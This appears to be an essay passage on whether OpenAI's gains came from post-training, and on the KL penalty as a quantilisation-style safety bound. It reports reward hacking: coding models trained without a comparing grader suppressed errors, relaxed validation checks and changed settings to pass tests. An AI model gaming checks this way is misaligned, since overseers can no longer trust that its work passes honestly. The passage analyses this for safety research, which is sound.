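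OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their average loss per token on text kept out of training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

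If that is right, post-training has contributed a great deal. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Two base models with the same average loss also aren't necessarily equally good starting points, because, as Chen and colleagues showed, the loss can fail to reflect changes in how well a model covers rare correct responses. And post-training includes both reinforcement learning and SFT on other models' solutions, so we can't tell from the perplexity figures which of them was responsible.

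### Nearness as a safety argument

Some alignment researchers see the KL penalty as a form of quantilisation, a proposal for limiting how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser samples at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted distribution, such as what people would ordinarily do, rather than looking for the best possible action. No action can become more than 100 times as probable as it was in that distribution. A disastrous strategy that had a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand, even if it mistakenly gets the highest reward.

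The penalised optimum gives a similar guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as probable as before. That factor is about 100 at β = 0.22 but 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a penalty that looks reasonable may protect very little. A measured KL divergence guarantees even less. Sampling from the top 1% gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but another model with the same divergence could, in the worst case, produce the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time.

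The argument also depends on the starting distribution being trustworthy. Pre-training text includes deception and malice, and the emergent misalignment experiments suggest that small changes can elicit such behaviour. Another objection is that the penalty mostly keeps the language natural. A model can write fluent, ordinary sentences that lead to a harmful plan while making only a few decisions to which the base model would have assigned low probability.

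Developers mainly adopted the penalty because models degenerated without it, so they have little reason to keep it once training is stable by other means. Resetting the reference model also weakens the penalty's protection. Supporters can reply that on-policy training preserves part of that protection, because a model can't be rewarded for a strategy it never tries. A bizarre plan that starts with a negligible probability should therefore stay improbable unless training first makes its component steps more common.

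This protection weakens as runs grow. In 750,000 responses, a strategy with a probability of one in a million has about a 53% chance of appearing at least once, and training can then reinforce it. The protection also doesn't help against misconduct that is already common. When Xiaomi trained coding models without a grader that compared solutions, the models increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings to pass the tests. Human programmers under pressure do the same things, so a model can learn to do them more often without moving far from its base model.
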